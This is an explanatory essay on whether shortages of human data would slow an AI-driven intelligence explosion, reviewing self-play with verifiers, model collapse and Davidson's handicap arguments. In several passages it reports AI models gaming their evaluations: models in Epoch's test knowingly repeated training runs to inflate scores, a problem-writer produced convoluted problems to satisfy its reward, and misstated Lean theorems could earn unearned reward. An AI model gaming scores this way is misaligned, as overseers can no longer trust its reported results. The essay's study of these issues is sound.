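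Claude researched how people and AI had done each task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the rating. A model might overrate its own contribution, particularly since Epoch found that models prefer their own output to better human work. The sample could also miss tacit skills, because it came from documents and messages, which wouldn't include decisions a researcher made alone or in conversation. Reed worries most about the tasks that are hardest to find in written records.

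The 26% estimate is compatible with the failures in the other tests. Engineering makes up much of the work at an AI company, and Kirgis and colleagues' agents could do it. A person who gives a high-level instruction has also already decided what is worth doing. The UK government's AI Security Institute similarly says in its *Technical primer* of November 2026 that agents write code, run experiments and sometimes test their own ideas, but people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

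In June 2026, Anthropic described a smaller role for people, saying they were responsible for only a single-digit percentage of directional decisions, according to The Decoder. But that percentage doesn't measure how important the decisions were. For example, an agent might make 95 small choices about how to run an experiment while a researcher makes five about whether to pursue the project at all.

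Even a small amount of human work can limit how fast research goes. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. At 90%, it would go 10 times as fast, and at 99%, 100 times. A shortage of data on research taste could therefore mean that people still have to do some of the work, while still allowing very fast progress.

The remaining human work might also grow, because more agents produce more results for people to judge. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert makes this point in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*. He thinks a researcher gains a lot from directing three or four agents, but that few people could get more value from 30 or 40, let alone find work for hundreds every day.

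### A lack of data or something else?

Lambert thinks models are good at improving a single score but weak at research, where the best researchers have to make many ideas work together. He doesn't attribute this weakness to missing data. He estimates that more than 90% of the difficulty of training a model well after pretraining comes from getting the last 1 to 3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at other tasks. Recordings of researchers might help a model learn how they balance these goals, but developers would still need a way to tell whether the model had made a good trade-off.

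Some of the failures don't seem to come from a lack of knowledge. Transcripts from Epoch's test show both models understood that repeating training runs would inflate their scores, but they did it anyway. The AI reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' test could identify many of the flaws that led human experts to reject the papers. If models already recognise bad research, better training incentives might improve their work without many new human examples. But a model that can recognise a weak experiment may not be able to design a strong one. Both papers in Kirgis and colleagues' test were also bad, so it can't show whether the AI reviewers would have approved of a good one.

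The SDPO result fits either explanation. Models failed even when they knew the method, and a sceptic could argue that this was because the published paper left out the practical knowledge needed to use it. Or one could argue that human data was available and didn't solve the problem, so more of it might not either. Similarly, Epoch's designers showed Fable 5.1 many examples of their graphics and got back a cluttered chart. But the model only saw those examples in its instructions, and training on them might have worked better.

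The agents' poor use of time could have several causes too. Researchers rarely write down how they divide a week between exploring ideas and testing them, so a model may have seen few examples. If so, recordings of long human projects would help. The model might also have learned to finish quickly because most of its training tasks were short, in which case longer tasks might be enough. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether the agents lacked creativity, lacked judgement or got stuck on an early conclusion.

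The rise in Anthropic's estimate from less than 1% to 26% in six months is some evidence against Reed's prediction of slow, repeated rounds of data collection. METR also found that progress at Anthropic had sped up, and Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. However, most of the gains may have come in engineering, where Reed expects data to be plentiful. Anthropic may also have bought a lot of expert data during those months.

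An AI company could test the sceptics' explanation by training one copy of a model on several hundred recorded research projects and spending the same amount on AI-made training tasks for another copy. Both would work on questions from unpublished papers, and experts would grade the results without knowing which copy had produced them. A large advantage for the first copy would support Reed and Patel. If the second copy did just as well, companies could probably automate AI research without waiting for people to record more of their work.

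## Can synthetic data and verifiers replace human data?

In mathematics and programming, where a program can check many of the answers, companies can already train models on problems and solutions that no person wrote. In published experiments without an outside check, the gains from such training have tended to stop within a few rounds.

### One problem, eight attempts

Suppose a developer wants a model to prove that *n*³ − *n* is divisible by 6 for every whole number *n*. The model writes its proofs in Lean, a programming language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows. In the first round, the model makes eight attempts and Lean accepts one. The developer throws away the seven failures and trains the model to make the successful proof more likely. Lean might then accept three of eight attempts in the second round and five in the third.

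These pass rates are invented, but *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) ran this kind of cycle on 3,323 problems, with eight attempts at each per round. It trained only on problems with a pass rate of 50% or less, to concentrate on hard ones. Another way to stop easy problems from filling the training set is to keep at most one solution per problem, as *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) did.

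If all eight attempts fail, the developer has nothing to keep. Some training methods also learn from failures, by comparing each attempt's score with the average for its group, but when every attempt scores zero, none is better than average. The same thing happens when all eight succeed. Liu, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *Explorer-Zero*, give the probability that a group of *G* attempts teaches the model nothing, if each attempt succeeds with probability *p*:

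probability of no signal = *p*^*G* + (1 − *p*)^*G*

For groups of eight, this gives:

| Pass rate | Chance that eight attempts teach nothing |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 99% |
| 1% | 92% |
| 12.5% | 34% |
| 50% | 1% |
| 90% | 43% |

The cycle therefore works best on problems that the model can already solve some of the time. More attempts help, but at a pass rate of 0.1%, the developer needs about 700 for an even chance of at least one success. If the model never succeeds, the developer needs another approach, such as starting with an easier problem that leads towards the hard one. That easier problem could come from a teacher or, in self-play, from a model.

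### Models that set their own problems

Self-play began with games. AlphaZero, for example, learned chess and Go by playing against itself, and the rules determined who won. With language models, one copy of a model usually writes problems and another tries to solve them. The problem writer typically gets the highest reward for problems that the solver gets right about half the time, so the problems get harder as the solver improves.

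In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a single model writes problems and solves them, and a computer checks the answers by running code. In mathematics and coding, the resulting model outperformed similar models trained on tens of thousands of human-selected examples. The "zero" means that this stage of training used no human data, but the model had already learned from human text.

A sorting program can pass every test and still fail on a list nobody tried. Wilf and colleagues instead used formal verification, which proves that a program meets its specification for every permitted input. They started with 274 specifications derived from human-written problems and used no human-written solutions for training. One model wrote new specifications and another wrote programs to meet them. On 78 separate problems, the program-writing model succeeded on its first try 25% of the time, compared with 11% for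 a model trained only on the original 274. Performance kept improving as they added problems and training rounds.

Liu and colleagues extended self-play to tasks that take many steps. One of their tests used AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. A model can't easily tell from the opening screen what is possible, so the task-setting model first explores and completes a task itself. The software records the final state of the apps and some intermediate states, and the solver has to reach the same final state from a written description. A solver that fails still gets partial credit for the intermediate states it reached, so the model can learn from a group of eight failed attempts if some got further than others.

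The solver completed 59.67% of AppWorld's test tasks, compared with 62.65% for a model trained on human-written tasks. AppWorld's creators had spent five months producing their data, so a model came close to replacing a lot of human work. In AppWorld and two other environments, self-play followed by training on the human-written tasks did better than training on those tasks alone. But people had built the simulated apps, and the method can't teach a model about apps that nobody has simulated.

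### Do the gains last?

Several groups have studied R-Zero, a self-play method with no outside check. One copy of a model writes questions, another answers each question many times, and the most common answer counts as correct. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran R-Zero for 15 rounds on a small model. Accuracy on a separate mathematics test peaked in round 4, stayed roughly level for a few rounds, and began to decline in round 9.

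Training a model on the majority vote among its own answers eventually stops improving it. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and the model is right 60% of the time on one question and 40% on another. The majority of nine attempts will be right 73% of the time on the first question but only 27% on the second. Training on the majority answer therefore improves the model on questions it usually gets right and worsens it on questions it usually gets wrong. Once the model gives the same answer nearly every time, its answers already match the majority, so further training on them changes little.

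Researchers disagree about what causes the later decline. Wang and colleagues list three explanations from earlier work: models exploit the scoring rule, the questions lose variety, or models become about as good at producing answers as they are at judging them. They measure how much new material each round contains compared with the previous one. This measure reached zero in round 3, just before accuracy peaked, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop.

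Two other papers found evidence for the loss of variety. According to *R-Diverse* (2026), R-Zero's performance typically levels off or declines after three rounds, partly because questions that look different keep testing the same skill. A question about trains and another about filling a bath, for example, might both require calculating rates. Rewarding more meaningful variety kept performance rising for all five rounds. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) reports that the question-writer stagnates early and that standard measures of variety don't detect this. Restoring variety raised the solver's average score by 4.4 points in an 8-billion-parameter model.

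A perfect verifier doesn't solve this problem. Lean confirms that a proof is valid, but it can't distinguish a useful theorem from a pointless one. When Bailey and colleagues rewarded a model for writing problems of the right difficulty, it learned to write long, convoluted ones. More than 80% ended up requiring a proof that at least one of several statements was true, and practising on them did little to help the solver with the original problems.

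They therefore added a third copy of the model, the Guide, which scored each new problem on how clean it was and how closely it related to a problem that the solver hadn't yet solved. With the Guide, a model with 7 billion parameters kept improving over about 200 rounds and eventually solved more of the 3,323 problems than a model almost 100 times its size. That comparison favors the small model, because its total includes any problem it solved even once in up to 1,600 attempts, while the large model had four attempts at each. A fairer comparison is with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same small model. Self-play passed that method's projected limit in fewer than 80 rounds, and its own projected limit was about 7% higher.

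Bailey and colleagues fitted their results with a curve that always levels off, so the projection can't show whether self-play could continue indefinitely. They also studied a fixed set of problems, most of them between grade school and undergraduate level, and a model can do no better than solve all of them. A software intelligence explosion would need an expanding set of problems.

In theory, synthetic data and verifiers could replace human data. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) treats mathematics as a network in which related theorems are neighbours. If the network is well connected, a model that proposes theorems by wandering from neighbour to neighbour can make the number of proved theorems grow exponentially. But proving more theorems doesn't necessarily make a model more capable, and Chen and Li also look for ways to stop the proposer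 from producing artificially complex theorems of little importance.

All of these experiments used much smaller models than the leading companies use. The early plateaus could reflect small models' limited ability to choose useful problems, in which case larger models would improve further before levelling off. The experiments still show that adding rounds isn't enough by itself, and that problems can be poorly chosen even when every answer is correct.

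### Thinking longer, then training on the result

A model can also produce better training data than usual by working longer on each problem. Suppose it answers 20% of a set of hard problems correctly when it responds immediately, but 50% when it reasons for an hour, tries several approaches and checks its steps. Researchers call this use of extra reasoning amplification. The developer then trains the model to give the better answers immediately, which is called distillation. If the new model gets 40% right immediately, an hour of reasoning might take it to 65%, and the developer can repeat the process.

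AlphaZero combined this with self-play. It searched many possible continuations before each move and found better moves than its neural network would have chosen alone. It then trained the network to choose those moves without the search.

In his Forethought post, Davidson expects automated researchers to do something similar, spending a lot of time and scarce compute to produce demonstrations better than any in their training data. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind analysis, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) think it plausible that AI already creates better training data for its successors this way, using "thinking" models that reason at length before they answer.

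Amplification helps only where extra time leads to better answers. Someone checking a long proof can find a mistake by rechecking each step. But reasoning alone can't show how a new training method performs on a large model if the answer depends on facts that nobody has measured. A long argument can also reach a wrong conclusion, and without a check, distillation trains the model to reach that conclusion faster.

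### Proofs that nobody had written

Mathematics provides the clearest evidence that AI can go beyond its human examples. In August 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems whose main results had not advanced for at least a decade. It said each solution cost less than $2,000, but as Willison pointed out, it did not say how many other problems it tried and failed to solve.

A much larger release in October gave a better idea of the success rate. OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that had worked on about 4,000 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model produced results on 372 of the problems, or about 9%. It fully solved 63% of these and settled special cases of another 27%. One manuscript proves a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the spacing of prime numbers. An AI-written proof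 of the full hypothesis followed in November.

Nobody had solved these problems before, so the model could not have copied the solutions. The results establish that AI can produce correct work for which no human example exists. But people had posed the problems, and the model had learned mathematics from human work. The results don't show how the model acquired its ability, which could have come from self-play, expert demonstrations, the mathematical literature or a combination. They also don't show whether training on the new solutions would produce a model much better at mathematics.

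The cost of such examples is modest. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result took $100 to $1,000 of computing. If failures cost as much as successes, each successful result cost about $1,100 to $11,000 once the failures are included. At the $150 an hour that Project Mercury paid its bankers, $11,000 would buy about 73 hours of human work, far less than a mathematician would normally need for an open problem.

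About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, according to Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code. This is consistent with the idea that checking catches mistakes, but three cases are too few to prove it.

A Lean proof only establishes the statement written in Lean, which may differ from the one the mathematician had in mind. By Fermat's Last Theorem, *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* never equals *c*^*n* for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. Lean's standard natural numbers include zero, so a Lean version that doesn't exclude it is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake does little harm, since no proof of the false statement will pass. A mistake that makes a statement true but far too easy is more dangerous, because a model could earn a reward for proving it.

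Xena notes that for about 38 of the 290 results that came with Lean code, the code doesn't state the main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, and some of the code proves an intermediate result. Training on such a proof would still teach correct mathematics, but counting it as a solution to the original problem would reward the model for work it hadn't done. AI often makes errors in the statements when it translates ordinary mathematics into Lean. Bailey and colleagues started with 5,000 translated problems and discarded about a third because another model judged that a translation error had made them impossible.

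The checker can have bugs as well. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) reports that AI agents have found flaws in Lean's kernel, the small program that decides whether a proof is valid. Lean now comes with four additional checkers, so a false proof would have to get past all of them. Claude wrote one of the four and proved it consistent, under heavy supervision by Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how mathematicians used this checker to test the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being told to.

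Verifiers need not be a fixed human contribution, since AI found the bugs and wrote much of the fix. But someone still has to confirm that the statement in Lean means what it should, and that can take a long time. Xena gives the example of a recent AI proof of the classification of finite simple groups, an enormous theorem about symmetry. The statement alone relies on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, and the blog's author had met nobody who had carefully checked all of them.

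### Copies of copies

The best-known objection to synthetic data is model collapse. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues studied what happens when successive generations of models learn from the output of earlier ones. The models quickly lost variety, and rare material disappeared first.

Suppose that one document in 1,000 mentions an obscure fact, and each generation trains on 1,000 documents written by the previous one. The first sample has a 37% chance of containing no mention of the fact. A model trained without the fact can't pass it on, so the loss is permanent. After ten generations, the fact has about an 84% chance of being lost, even if every model perfectly reproduces how often it appears in the training data.

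A fact that has disappeared can return if the developer keeps some real data. If 100 of the 1,000 documents in each generation come from the original human collection, the fact has about a 10% chance of returning in the next generation. The developer can reuse the old human documents for this and needs no new ones. Davidson notes that with current methods, purely synthetic data often does worse than a mixture with some human data, but this doesn't imply that the stock of human data has to grow.

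Checking a model's outputs removes errors, but it can't restore a fact that no model has retained, and it can even reduce variety. When Bailey and colleagues tried a popular reinforcement learning method, the model solving the problems began producing attempts that were too similar. This can also leave the model that sets the problems with little to learn from, because near-identical attempts tend to succeed or fail together. Developers who rely on synthetic data therefore need to check outputs and also preserve variety.

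### Zenil's closed loop

Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, turns model collapse into a general argument against self-improvement. He uses α for the share of each generation's training data that is fresh and comes from the real world. The rest comes from the previous model:

training data = α × real data + (1 − α) × previous model's output

Each new model imitates this mixture as closely as it can. Zenil argues that a system capable of recursive self-improvement must eventually rely mostly on its own output, so α falls towards zero. This causes two problems.

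Variety declines because every finite sample misses some rare material. Each generation also makes small random errors, which accumulate without real data to correct them. In Zenil's equation for the model's average output, the typical error after 100 generations is ten times the error after one. If α, the share of real data, stayed at 10%, the error would level off at about 2.3 times the one-generation error.

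Zenil supports this with the data-processing inequality. This theorem implies that processing data can't add information about where the data came from, just as a photocopy of a photocopy can't show details that the first copy lost.

The argument assumes that each model only imitates its predecessor. Under that assumption, if a model proves a theorem in one of eight attempts, its successor will also fail seven times out of eight. The generate-and-check cycle breaks this assumption by removing the failed proofs, so the successor imitates something better than its predecessor's usual output. The data-processing inequality still holds, but it doesn't apply to the whole cycle because Lean's results come from outside the model.

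Zenil anticipates this objection and accepts that his results don't cover systems in which a formal, executable environment determines which answers are correct, as the rules of a game do. But he thinks this kind of self-improvement requires a perfect verifier, which open-ended fields such as language and physical science don't have. He argues that a grader that is itself a trained model would collapse in the same way, and that if the grader were a fixed rule of thumb, the model being trained would learn to exploit it.

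An imperfect checker can still help a model improve. Suppose that a checker accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. If 10% of a model's answers are right, then 69% of the accepted answers are right, so the training data is far better than the model's normal output. If only 1% of its answers are right, only 17% of the accepted ones are. The accepted answers are therefore least reliable on the hardest problems, which matter most for further progress. Training on them can also make things worse by teaching the model to produce the kinds of wrong answer that the checker accepts.

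The other weak point is the claim that a self-improving system must end up relying on its own output. Without people, it could still test its ideas against the world. Zenil himself writes that what matters is whether a proposed law or design survives a test whose outcome the model's beliefs don't determine. Experiments in AI research, such as training a model on a new dataset and measuring its performance, are tests of this kind, so a data centre that runs them isn't closed in the sense his theorems require.

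Genewein and colleagues are optimistic about data for a similar reason. They think AI may overcome a shortage of high-quality data "relatively smoothly" by learning from its own interactions, both in simulations and in the real world. They also say that current methods may equally run into natural limits by the end of the decade. AppWorld shows on a small scale how such training could work, but AI can learn from a simulation only what the simulation's designers built into it. Real-world interaction doesn't have that limitation, but it is slower.

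### Work without a cheap check

Zenil's argument is strongest where no program can tell good work from bad, as with much research planning and writing. For such work, developers often use another model as the grader. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025), a model learns from data it generates, and a reward model scores the results according to what people tend to prefer. This improved a pretrained model with no further training data, especially in conversation. The paper acknowledges that without a verifiable right answer, the model can improve only as far as the quality of the reward model's scores and human knowledge of the physical world allow. The paper predicts that this limit will move once AI can collect its own observations.

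A grader improves the training data only if its mistakes differ from the solver's. Suppose 30% of a model's research plans are good. If a grader approves 90% of the good plans and 30% of the bad ones, 56% of the approved plans would be good, so training on them should help. If the grader makes the same mistakes as the solver and approves 90% of the bad plans too, the share of good plans would stay at 30%, and training on them would make the model more confident but no better.

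Bailey and colleagues' experiment shows that a model's judgement can add a useful signal. The Guide was a copy of the same 7-billion-parameter model that set and solved the problems, and the copy setting the problems deteriorated without it. Recognising an ugly theorem is apparently easier than avoiding writing one. The developers also didn't train the Guide on the new problems, so it couldn't drift with the other two copies in the way Zenil predicts.

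But people had told the Guide what to look for. The researchers did a long test run, identified flaws in the generated problems, and revised the Guide's instructions to penalise those flaws. This produced a fairly simple set of criteria that the Guide could apply to every new problem in the main experiment. The Guide was in one sense repeating human judgement, but it applied a small, fixed amount of that judgement to many more problems, which is what a software intelligence explosion would need if human data stopped growing. The danger is that a much more capable question-writer would find new ways to satisfy the same criteria with flawed problems, and people would have to keep revising them.

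Research taste is harder to write down. A company could train a better reviewer than the ones in Kirgis and colleagues' test by comparing its predictions about research ideas with the results of trying them. That would replace human opinion with experimental results, but each result takes compute.

The number of results a company could collect depends on the size of its experiments. With 100,000 chips, it could run about 290,000 projects a year of the size that Epoch allowed its models (3,000 GPU-hours). By comparison, 1,000 people might record about 1,300 outcomes in four months. But some ideas show their value only in a full-scale training run. If each such run occupied all 100,000 chips for two months, the company would get six results a year.

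## What happens when AI becomes better than its best human examples?

Human examples are much less useful to a model that already does better work than the people who made them. In his Forethought post, Davidson expects this to slow a software intelligence explosion, because data quality becomes harder to improve once it surpasses human quality and because AI begins to use techniques that no person has written about. He still thinks progress would accelerate, and he would be surprised if these problems made the explosion take more than twice as long. His conclusion holds only if the slowdown stays roughly the same size from one generation of AI to the next.

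### Above the human-quality ceiling

So far, developers have mostly improved their data by finding or copying good human work. They filter out web pages that are far worse than the best human work, and add data close to that standard through augmentation, such as rewriting good examples in new ways. Companies also pay experts for demonstrations. By mid-2026 the supplier Mercor reportedly had gross revenue of about $2 billion a year, but Davidson warns that suppliers' revenues overstate how much top expert work reaches the leading models, because they include the suppliers' margins, work by non-experts and sales to other customers.

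Davidson describes all these methods as extracting quality that already exists in people's minds or in things they have built. RL environments often do the same. Startups such as Mechanize turn real software into training tasks. If the task is to reproduce a program that engineers wrote, a model that reproduces it perfectly gets the maximum score and can learn nothing more from the task. To train a better programmer, the company needs a task whose best solution is better than any existing program.

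Once AI surpasses its best human examples, it has to create better ones itself. A weaker model can learn to build spreadsheets from a banker's normal work, but a model with no better teacher has to produce examples that are better than its own normal work. It could do this by thinking about each example for much longer, for instance, which takes time and scarce compute. Davidson expects this to work, but more slowly than extracting skills from human examples.

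The slowdown would be large only if past progress depended heavily on better human data, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests it might have. In Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), much of the gain from data came from better selection of human web pages, which is extraction in Davidson's sense. Forecasts that extrapolate the historical trend therefore assume that AI can keep finding similarly large gains elsewhere.

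The ceiling is a very vague concept, as Davidson says. For example, an engineer can ask a model for a program that runs faster than any existing version, then time the result. The task yields data above the ceiling even though the engineer could not have written the program, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. People can therefore help models past the ceiling where results are easy to measure, but they are less help with skills that a model learns by imitation, such as choosing a research question.

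### The paradigm tax

The second slowdown comes from what Davidson calls the paradigm tax. When AI first matches people at AI research, it will probably still learn much less efficiently than they do. Today's language models train on 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime. Davidson expects AI to make up for this inefficiency with speed, many copies and a huge amount of human material about current methods.

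For example, models learned how transformers work from millions of blog posts, tutorials, forum answers and pieces of code. If AI invents a replacement for the transformer, no such material will exist for the replacement, and inventing it won't bring the understanding that comes from years of use. Davidson compares this to general relativity, which physicists understand far better now than Einstein did in 1917.

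He expects an explosion to produce techniques at least as important as mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of the network for each token. Some would probably be as important as the transformer. AI might also invent new programming languages and ways of organising research, which would make old code and RL environments less relevant. A company's AI could match its human researchers on the techniques it learned from people, then fall behind the researchers again after replacing those techniques.

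An obvious solution is for the AI to write about its inventions and for the company to train the next model on the results. A model that learns inefficiently would need more than a few papers, but the AI could easily write more. A million 1,000-word tutorials would total a billion words, a tiny fraction of the trillions that leading models train on. Finding out what the tutorials should say would be harder. People learned where transformers fail by using them for years, and AI would have to run experiments with a new technique to learn where it fails. Some of that experience would come from doing research, since thousands of copies of the AI would be using the technique and running into its problems.

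A company could also avoid the tax by not adopting the technique. Suppose a new architecture would make research 30% more productive once AI had mastered it, but AI could currently reach only 60% of that productivity. Switching would then cut research output by 22% in the short run. Davidson also counts giving up such a technique as a slowdown, because it leaves fewer promising directions to explore.

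The tax would last until AI could master a new technique without a large body of human writing about it. Davidson credits the researcher Carl Shulman with the point that AI would eventually learn new paradigms much better than people do. Nobody can have years of experience with a month-old technique, but thousands of copies of an AI could practise it at once and pool what they learned. New paradigms would then favour AI over human researchers.

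By Davidson's rough numbers, software could still improve faster than it did before automation if both slowdowns were modest. When AI alone is as productive as the human researchers alone, he thinks the two together might supply ten times as much research labour as the people did. If labour accounts for half of research progress and compute for the other half, software would improve about three times as fast as before. If everything then took 50% longer, it would improve about twice as fast as before. But a faster pace doesn't guarantee that each further step takes less time than the last.

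### Why a constant handicap would not stop acceleration

In Davidson's example, without a data problem, AI takes 4 months to go from human level to somewhat superhuman, and 1 month from there to superintelligence. If having no better human examples to learn from makes both steps 50% longer, they take 6 and 1.5 months. The whole process takes 7.5 months instead of 5, but the second step is still a quarter as long as the first.

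He argues that the handicap should be similar at each step because no human examples are available for either. He says the same applies to new paradigms, since AI would start without a large corpus for whatever replaced the transformer, and again for whatever replaced that.

We can see what this argument requires by considering a longer series, in which the first step takes 10 months and each later step takes 0.7 times as long as the one before. The steps take 10, 7, 4.9 months and so on, and even an infinite number of them would take only about 33 months in total. The table compares this series with three kinds of handicap, each of which makes the first step 50% longer.

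| Handicap | Length of the first five steps, in months | Total for all steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 7, 4.9, 3.4, 2.4 | 33 months |
| Constant | 15, 10.5, 7.4, 5.1, 3.6 | 50 months |
| Grows 1.2 times per step | 15, 12.6, 10.6, 8.9, 7.5 | 94 months |
| Grows 1.5 times per step | 15, 15.8, 16.5, 17.4, 18.2 | No limit |

If the handicap is constant, every step takes 50% longer but progress still accelerates, as Davidson says. If the handicap is multiplied by 1.5 at each step, each step takes 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05 times as long as the last, so progress slows down. Acceleration ends once the handicap is multiplied by more than 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.43, at each step.

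His prediction about the total delay fails much more easily than his prediction about acceleration. In this example, a handicap that starts at 50% and grows by just 11% per step doubles the total time. Growth of 20% per step nearly triples it, even though each step is still shorter than the last.

The threshold also depends on how strong the acceleration was to begin with. In Davidson's example, the second step takes a quarter as long as the first, so the handicap would have to quadruple to stop the acceleration. Under the median settings in his earlier model with Houlden, each step takes about 0.7 times as long as the one before only if a step consists of ten doublings of software efficiency, so a handicap that grew by a few percent per doubling would stop the acceleration.

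Even a one-time slowdown would look alarming at first. If AI passed the ceiling after the second step, and every later step took 50% longer than it otherwise would have, the steps would last 10, 7, 7.4, 5.1 and 3.6 months. The third step would be longer than the second, as it would be at the start of a growing handicap, so observers would need to see at least one more step to tell the difference.

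Davidson also describes a scenario in which progress accelerates more once AI passes the ceiling. Data may already be getting harder to improve each year as its quality approaches the ceiling, and the historical trend would include that effect. Past the ceiling, the difficulty would stop growing, so *r* would be higher than an estimate based on the trend. If this effect had been making each step in the example take 10% longer, removing it would lower the ratio from 0.7 to 0.64 and the total from 33 months to about 28. He leans towards the one-time slowdown instead, because extracting good data and constructing it seem to him to be different kinds of work.

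### Reasons the handicap might grow

Davidson is right that AI can lose the benefit of better human examples only once, but he doesn't show that constructing replacements is equally hard every time. The historical estimates of *r* mostly reflect a period when developers could extract good data. If returns diminish faster for constructed data, each step will take longer than those estimates predict, by a growing margin.

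The most likely cause of this handicap is the difficulty of checking a model's work. As models improve, their mistakes may become harder to detect. Suppose half of a model's research results are flawed, and a reviewer accepts all the sound ones and catches 90% of the flawed ones. About 9% of the accepted results are then flawed. If half of the next model's results are also flawed but the reviewer catches only half of those, a third of the accepted results are flawed. The reviewer would usually be an AI that also improves, so the handicap would grow only if reviewing improved more slowly than the work under review. This matters less in mathematics, because a proof checker applies the same rules to advanced proofs as to simple ones.

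*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) discusses a similar objection from Cindy Wu, who wrote on X that Patel had skipped the hard part of automating research. She argued that most of the work of building general AI is turning vague goals into measures that a model can pursue without gaming them, and that this requires data and environments. Patel replied that AI research already has good measures, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, how many open mathematical problems it solves, and whether a model trained only on text from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

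Those measures would remain useful after AI passed human level, and people would not have to rewrite them for every generation. But they are better for checking whether a finished model has improved than for choosing the next experiment. If a test shows that a company's latest model is worse, the company still has to find out why. Some of the measures are also expensive, since testing the general relativity idea properly means training a new model on old text.

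Patel also argues that people whose only expertise is machine learning can improve data, which suggests that AI could automate this work. But his evidence is the pretraining experiment with Han, which doesn't show how hard it is to create examples better than anything people have written.

Limited compute could make the handicap grow more abruptly. Suppose a company starts by using 20% of its compute to generate data. If the compute needed for this grew 1.5 times per step while the stock of chips stayed fixed, the share would rise to 30%, 45% and 68%, and the next step would need more chips than the company has. Davidson and Houlden's equation implies that the first three increases would slow research by only about a quarter in total if experiments used all the remaining compute, so progress could still be accelerating just before the company ran out.

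Better software would offset some of this by reducing the compute AI needs for thinking. If efficiency doubled in one step, producing the data would take 1.5 times as much compute only if AI had to do three times as much thinking. That could happen if the hardest examples needed many more attempts, or if new techniques needed large-scale experiments before anyone could write reliable training material about them. Davidson notes that a very fast explosion would probably require companies to use less compute for each training run, which would also limit how much compute they could use to produce data for that run.

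Improving a model may also become more complicated. Lambert writes in Interconnects that post-training a leading general model is already extremely complex and "only getting more complex". If every improvement has to avoid damaging a growing number of existing abilities, AI would need more varied data and more tests at each stage. But this complexity could slow research even with unlimited human data, so only part of the slowdown would count as a data handicap.

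### Reasons it might stay constant or shrink

Losing human examples can slow research by no more than those examples currently speed it up. If they make research three times as fast, losing them completely can make each step at most three times as long. The total delay also depends on when the benefit is lost. In the ten-month example, losing all of it before the first step would raise the total from 33 months to 100. If the first step were unaffected and the slowdown factor then grew by 20% per step until it reached three, the total would be only about 52 months, because the later steps would be short anyway. Human examples would probably lose their relevance gradually, since the first new techniques would be variations on existing ones.

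Davidson also expects human experts to keep contributing until fairly deep into the explosion, especially in parts of research for which there is little data. AI might be much better at writing and running experiments while people remained better at judging an unusual result. He compares the potential gain to that of managing a team of 30 instead of doing the research alone. But people would have to learn about AI's inventions at human speed, so their judgement would become less useful the faster the techniques changed.

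Companies can also get more from the tasks they have. In today's reinforcement learning, a model may take hundreds or thousands of steps before it receives one score. Scoring the intermediate steps too would give it much more to learn from. Davidson thinks this could be a large one-time gain, so it could make up for an early handicap but not one that kept growing. Scoring these steps would require graders that can tell whether a step is useful before the final result is known.

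Davidson's best argument against a growing handicap may be that AI can help reduce it. A company can improve the learning algorithm so that the next technique requires less training material, as well as writing material for each new technique. A better way of teaching one paradigm would probably help with later ones, whereas a tutorial on a technique loses its value when that technique becomes obsolete.

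Davidson adds that the first slowdown could be small. In many areas, data quality has been approaching the human ceiling for some time. If software progress in those areas has not slowed, which he finds plausible, passing the ceiling may not slow it much either. Measuring progress separately in each area would be a useful test, if researchers could do it, but finding no slowdown would not settle the matter. Davidson says that a shortage of high-quality web text held back progress in 2025, while new techniques such as RL kept the overall pace up. A similar gain elsewhere could hide a slowdown from passing the ceiling. Data close to the ceiling also still benefits from human experts, so progress there is weak evidence of how well AI would do without them.

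### Replies to Davidson

Davidson's argument assumes that progress would accelerate without a data shortage. The technology writer and novelist Ramez Naam rejects that assumption in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). He estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be about five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself, and argues that keeping up the current pace of progress already takes exponentially more resources. If he is right, each step would take longer than the last with or without human data. A constant handicap from the data shortage would then slow progress further, but removing it would not produce an explosion.

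Naam also argued in September that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. METR's finding in November that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed weakens that point, although a doubling can come from a one-time increase in AI assistance. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers the finding moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion. Recent gains in capability had produced more extra research labour than he expected, but he learned less about whether that labour can replace compute. He concludes that the question "could still go either way", so although he makes the data argument, he is uncertain about its starting assumption.

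In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a November podcast with his colleague James Tillman, Davidson still argues that data bottlenecks would not stop an explosion.

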